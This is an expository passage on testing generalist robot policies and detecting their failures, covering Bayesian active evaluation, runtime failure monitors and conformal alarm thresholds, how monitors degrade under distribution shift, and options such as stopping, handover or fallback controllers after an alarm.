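A real robot can try only a few of the possible combinations of conditions. Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, choose these combinations by Bayesian active learning. They fit a statistical model that predicts the policy's score under every combination of listed factors and attaches an uncertainty to each prediction. One version, a Gaussian process, assumes that the scores under conditions $x$ and $x'$ have covariance

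$$k(x,x')=\sigma^2\exp\Big(-\sum_i\frac{(x_i-x'_i)^2}{\ell_i^2}\Big)$$

A result under one condition therefore reduces the uncertainty about similar conditions. The program learns the lengths $\ell_i$ from the results, and a factor with little effect gets a large one. Testing follows these steps:

1. Run the policy under 30 randomly chosen conditions.
2. Fit the model to all results so far.
3. Test the condition expected to be most informative. In the simplest version, this is the one with the most uncertain prediction.
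4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the trials run out.

To check the method, Liao and colleagues first tested π0 in 2,331 trials on three tasks, covering every feasible combination of 121 object positions, three table heights and three camera positions. They then used the recorded results to simulate the selection process. Active testing typically matched the best accuracy of random testing with 20 to 40 fewer trials out of 100. Each trial takes about a minute on this robot, so that saves less than an hour, but it would matter more in a plant where each trial takes a day.

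The method searches only the factors someone has listed. Liao and colleagues kept lighting and object orientation constant, so their model could not estimate how either affects the score. The model's uncertainty could be low for all 1,089 combinations of its three factors even if the policy would fail in dim light.

### Raising an alarm during use

A runtime monitor computes a score at each step and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. A novelty score measures how unlike the training data the current observation is. Ensemble disagreement measures how much the outputs of several separately trained networks differ. The outputs should differ most where the networks had little training data, but if all the networks learned the same misleading cue, they can output the same wrong action.

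Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, compared several scores that need only successful runs for training. Their own score uses a network that maps familiar observations to values with a standard normal distribution. Unfamiliar observations tend to give values far from zero, so the score is the squared length of the network's output. They report that their system, FAIL-Detect, detected failures faster and more accurately than earlier detectors, both in simulation and on real robots.

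Unfamiliar conditions do not always cause failure, though. In one test, a robot trained to wipe up spills with white and grey towels sometimes succeeded with a green one. A monitor that stopped the robot at every unfamiliar colour would prevent some successes.

Conformal prediction offers a way to set the threshold. In a simple version, the developer collects $n$ successful runs under familiar conditions and notes the highest score in each. The threshold $h$ is the $k$-th lowest of these, where $k=\lceil(n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$. With 99 runs and $\alpha=0.05$, it is the 95th lowest. If a new successful run comes from the same distribution, its highest score is equally likely to take any place in the combined ranking, so

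$$P\big(\max_t s_t>h\big)\;\le\;\alpha$$

This bounds only false alarms. A monitor whose score never changes would satisfy the bound without detecting any failures. Under new conditions, the bound no longer holds because the new run comes from a different distribution. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) states this limit explicitly.

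FAIL-Detect varies its threshold over the course of a run to suit different phases of the task. If a shift slows the robot down, the monitor may compare its score with the threshold for the wrong phase. The paper on perturbation-based uncertainty uses a constant threshold for this reason.

### Whether a monitor transfers to another shift

A monitor is also a learned model, so it may fail under the same unfamiliar conditions as the policy. Mahato and Ren (2026) tested this on five simulated tasks in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*. Covering part of the camera image with a black rectangle reduced OpenVLA's success rate from 57 to 17 per cent. They then trained a simple classifier to recognise the steps shortly before a failure from the activity of one of OpenVLA's layers.

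They measured its accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a step shortly before failure scores higher than a step from another part of a failed run. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

| Monitor and test condition | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Classifier, covered image as in training | 0.972 |
| Same classifier, shifted camera image | 0.689 |
| Variation in actions after small changes to the image, covered image | 0.496 |

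The classifier was much less accurate on the second shift, though still better than chance. It may have detected general image damage or progress through the task rather than signs of impending failure. The 0.972 figure is also inflated, because training and testing used the same tasks, starting positions and random seed. A third shift, in colour, caused no failures, so it couldn't be used to test the monitor.

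A high AUROC doesn't ensure a usable alarm either. With the threshold at the 95th percentile of single-step scores, the classifier gave an average of 3.32 warnings per episode with unaltered images. Some of these may have been justified, since the policy fails in 43 per cent of such episodes, but one failure can't account for three warnings. A limit on false alarms per step can still allow several false alarms in every run, which is why the conformal method above uses each run's highest score.

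Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, try to control missed failures as well. Their monitor, VLA-TuG, trains on the part of each failed run before the failure begins. They then look for thresholds that satisfy

$$P\big(\text{false-alarm rate}\le a\;\text{ and }\;\text{early-detection rate}\ge b\big)\;\ge\;1-\delta$$

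where early detection means an alarm no later than the start of the failure. This requires recorded failures, with their times labelled by hand. On familiar tasks, both targets held in every run for which the method certified a threshold. On unseen tasks, the false-alarm target held in 40 to 86 per cent of such runs, compared with at most 21 per cent for other detectors. That is a large improvement, but it also means that the guarantee failed in at least one run in seven as soon as the tasks changed.

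*SAFECAST* (2026) examines whether training and calibrating a detector on altered scenes makes it more robust. This may help with alterations similar to those the developers generated, but the detector could still fail on kinds of changes they didn't include.

The share of alarms that precede a failure also depends on how often the policy fails. Suppose a monitor detects 80 per cent of failures and raises false alarms in 10 per cent of successful runs. If the policy fails in 5 per cent of runs, only 30 per cent of alarms precede a failure. If a shift in conditions raises the failure rate to 50 per cent and the monitor's detection and false-alarm rates stay the same, the share rises to 89 per cent. Operators who learn to ignore alarms in normal use may therefore keep ignoring them after a shift, when most of them are correct.

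### What to do after an alarm

The simplest response is to stop, as Goel and colleagues' policy does when its validators disagree. A robot arm over an empty table can usually stop safely, but a quadcopter that cuts its motors falls. Stopping a car may be safe in town but cause a crash on a fast road. Suppose a driverless car stops in its lane just beyond a bend, where drivers behind it first see it from 80 m away. A driver at 30 m/s who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s² needs 109 m to stop, so hits the car. At 14 m/s, the same driver needs only 35 m.

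Handing control to a person avoids the need for a second automatic controller, but the person needs time to understand the situation, and a car at 30 m/s travels 150 m in five seconds. Remote staff can also receive too many requests at once, as they did during the San Francisco power cut.

Another option is to switch to a simple controller that engineers have verified, as several industrial plants did when a reading passed its limit. The switch must come while the simple controller can still recover. For example, suppose a plant's deviation $x$ follows $x(t+1)=1.2x(t)+u(t)$, with commands $u$ limited to between $-1$ and 1. At a deviation of 5, the strongest correction only holds the plant where it is, so recovery is possible only below 5. If the learned policy starts pushing the wrong way at full strength when the deviation is 3, the deviation reaches 4.6 after one step and 6.5 after two,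 so an alarm that takes two steps comes too late.

The verification also relies on a model of the plant, and the shift that caused the learned policy to fail may have made that model wrong too. If the actuator in this example loses half its strength, recovery is possible only from deviations below 2.5. The simple controller would then fail from a deviation of 3 even if the alarm came immediately. Engineers therefore need to check a fallback under faults as well as under normal conditions.

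The machine may instead adapt to the change. Podolinsky and colleagues' monitor predicts the type of failure, such as a missed grasp, so that a correction can address it, and they report higher task success in real experiments. But adaptation needs data from the changed system, and the machine must stay under control while it collects them. Adaptation can also worsen the machine's behavior when the real change is not among those the controller considers, as in the earlier example of a plant with an unmodelled delay.
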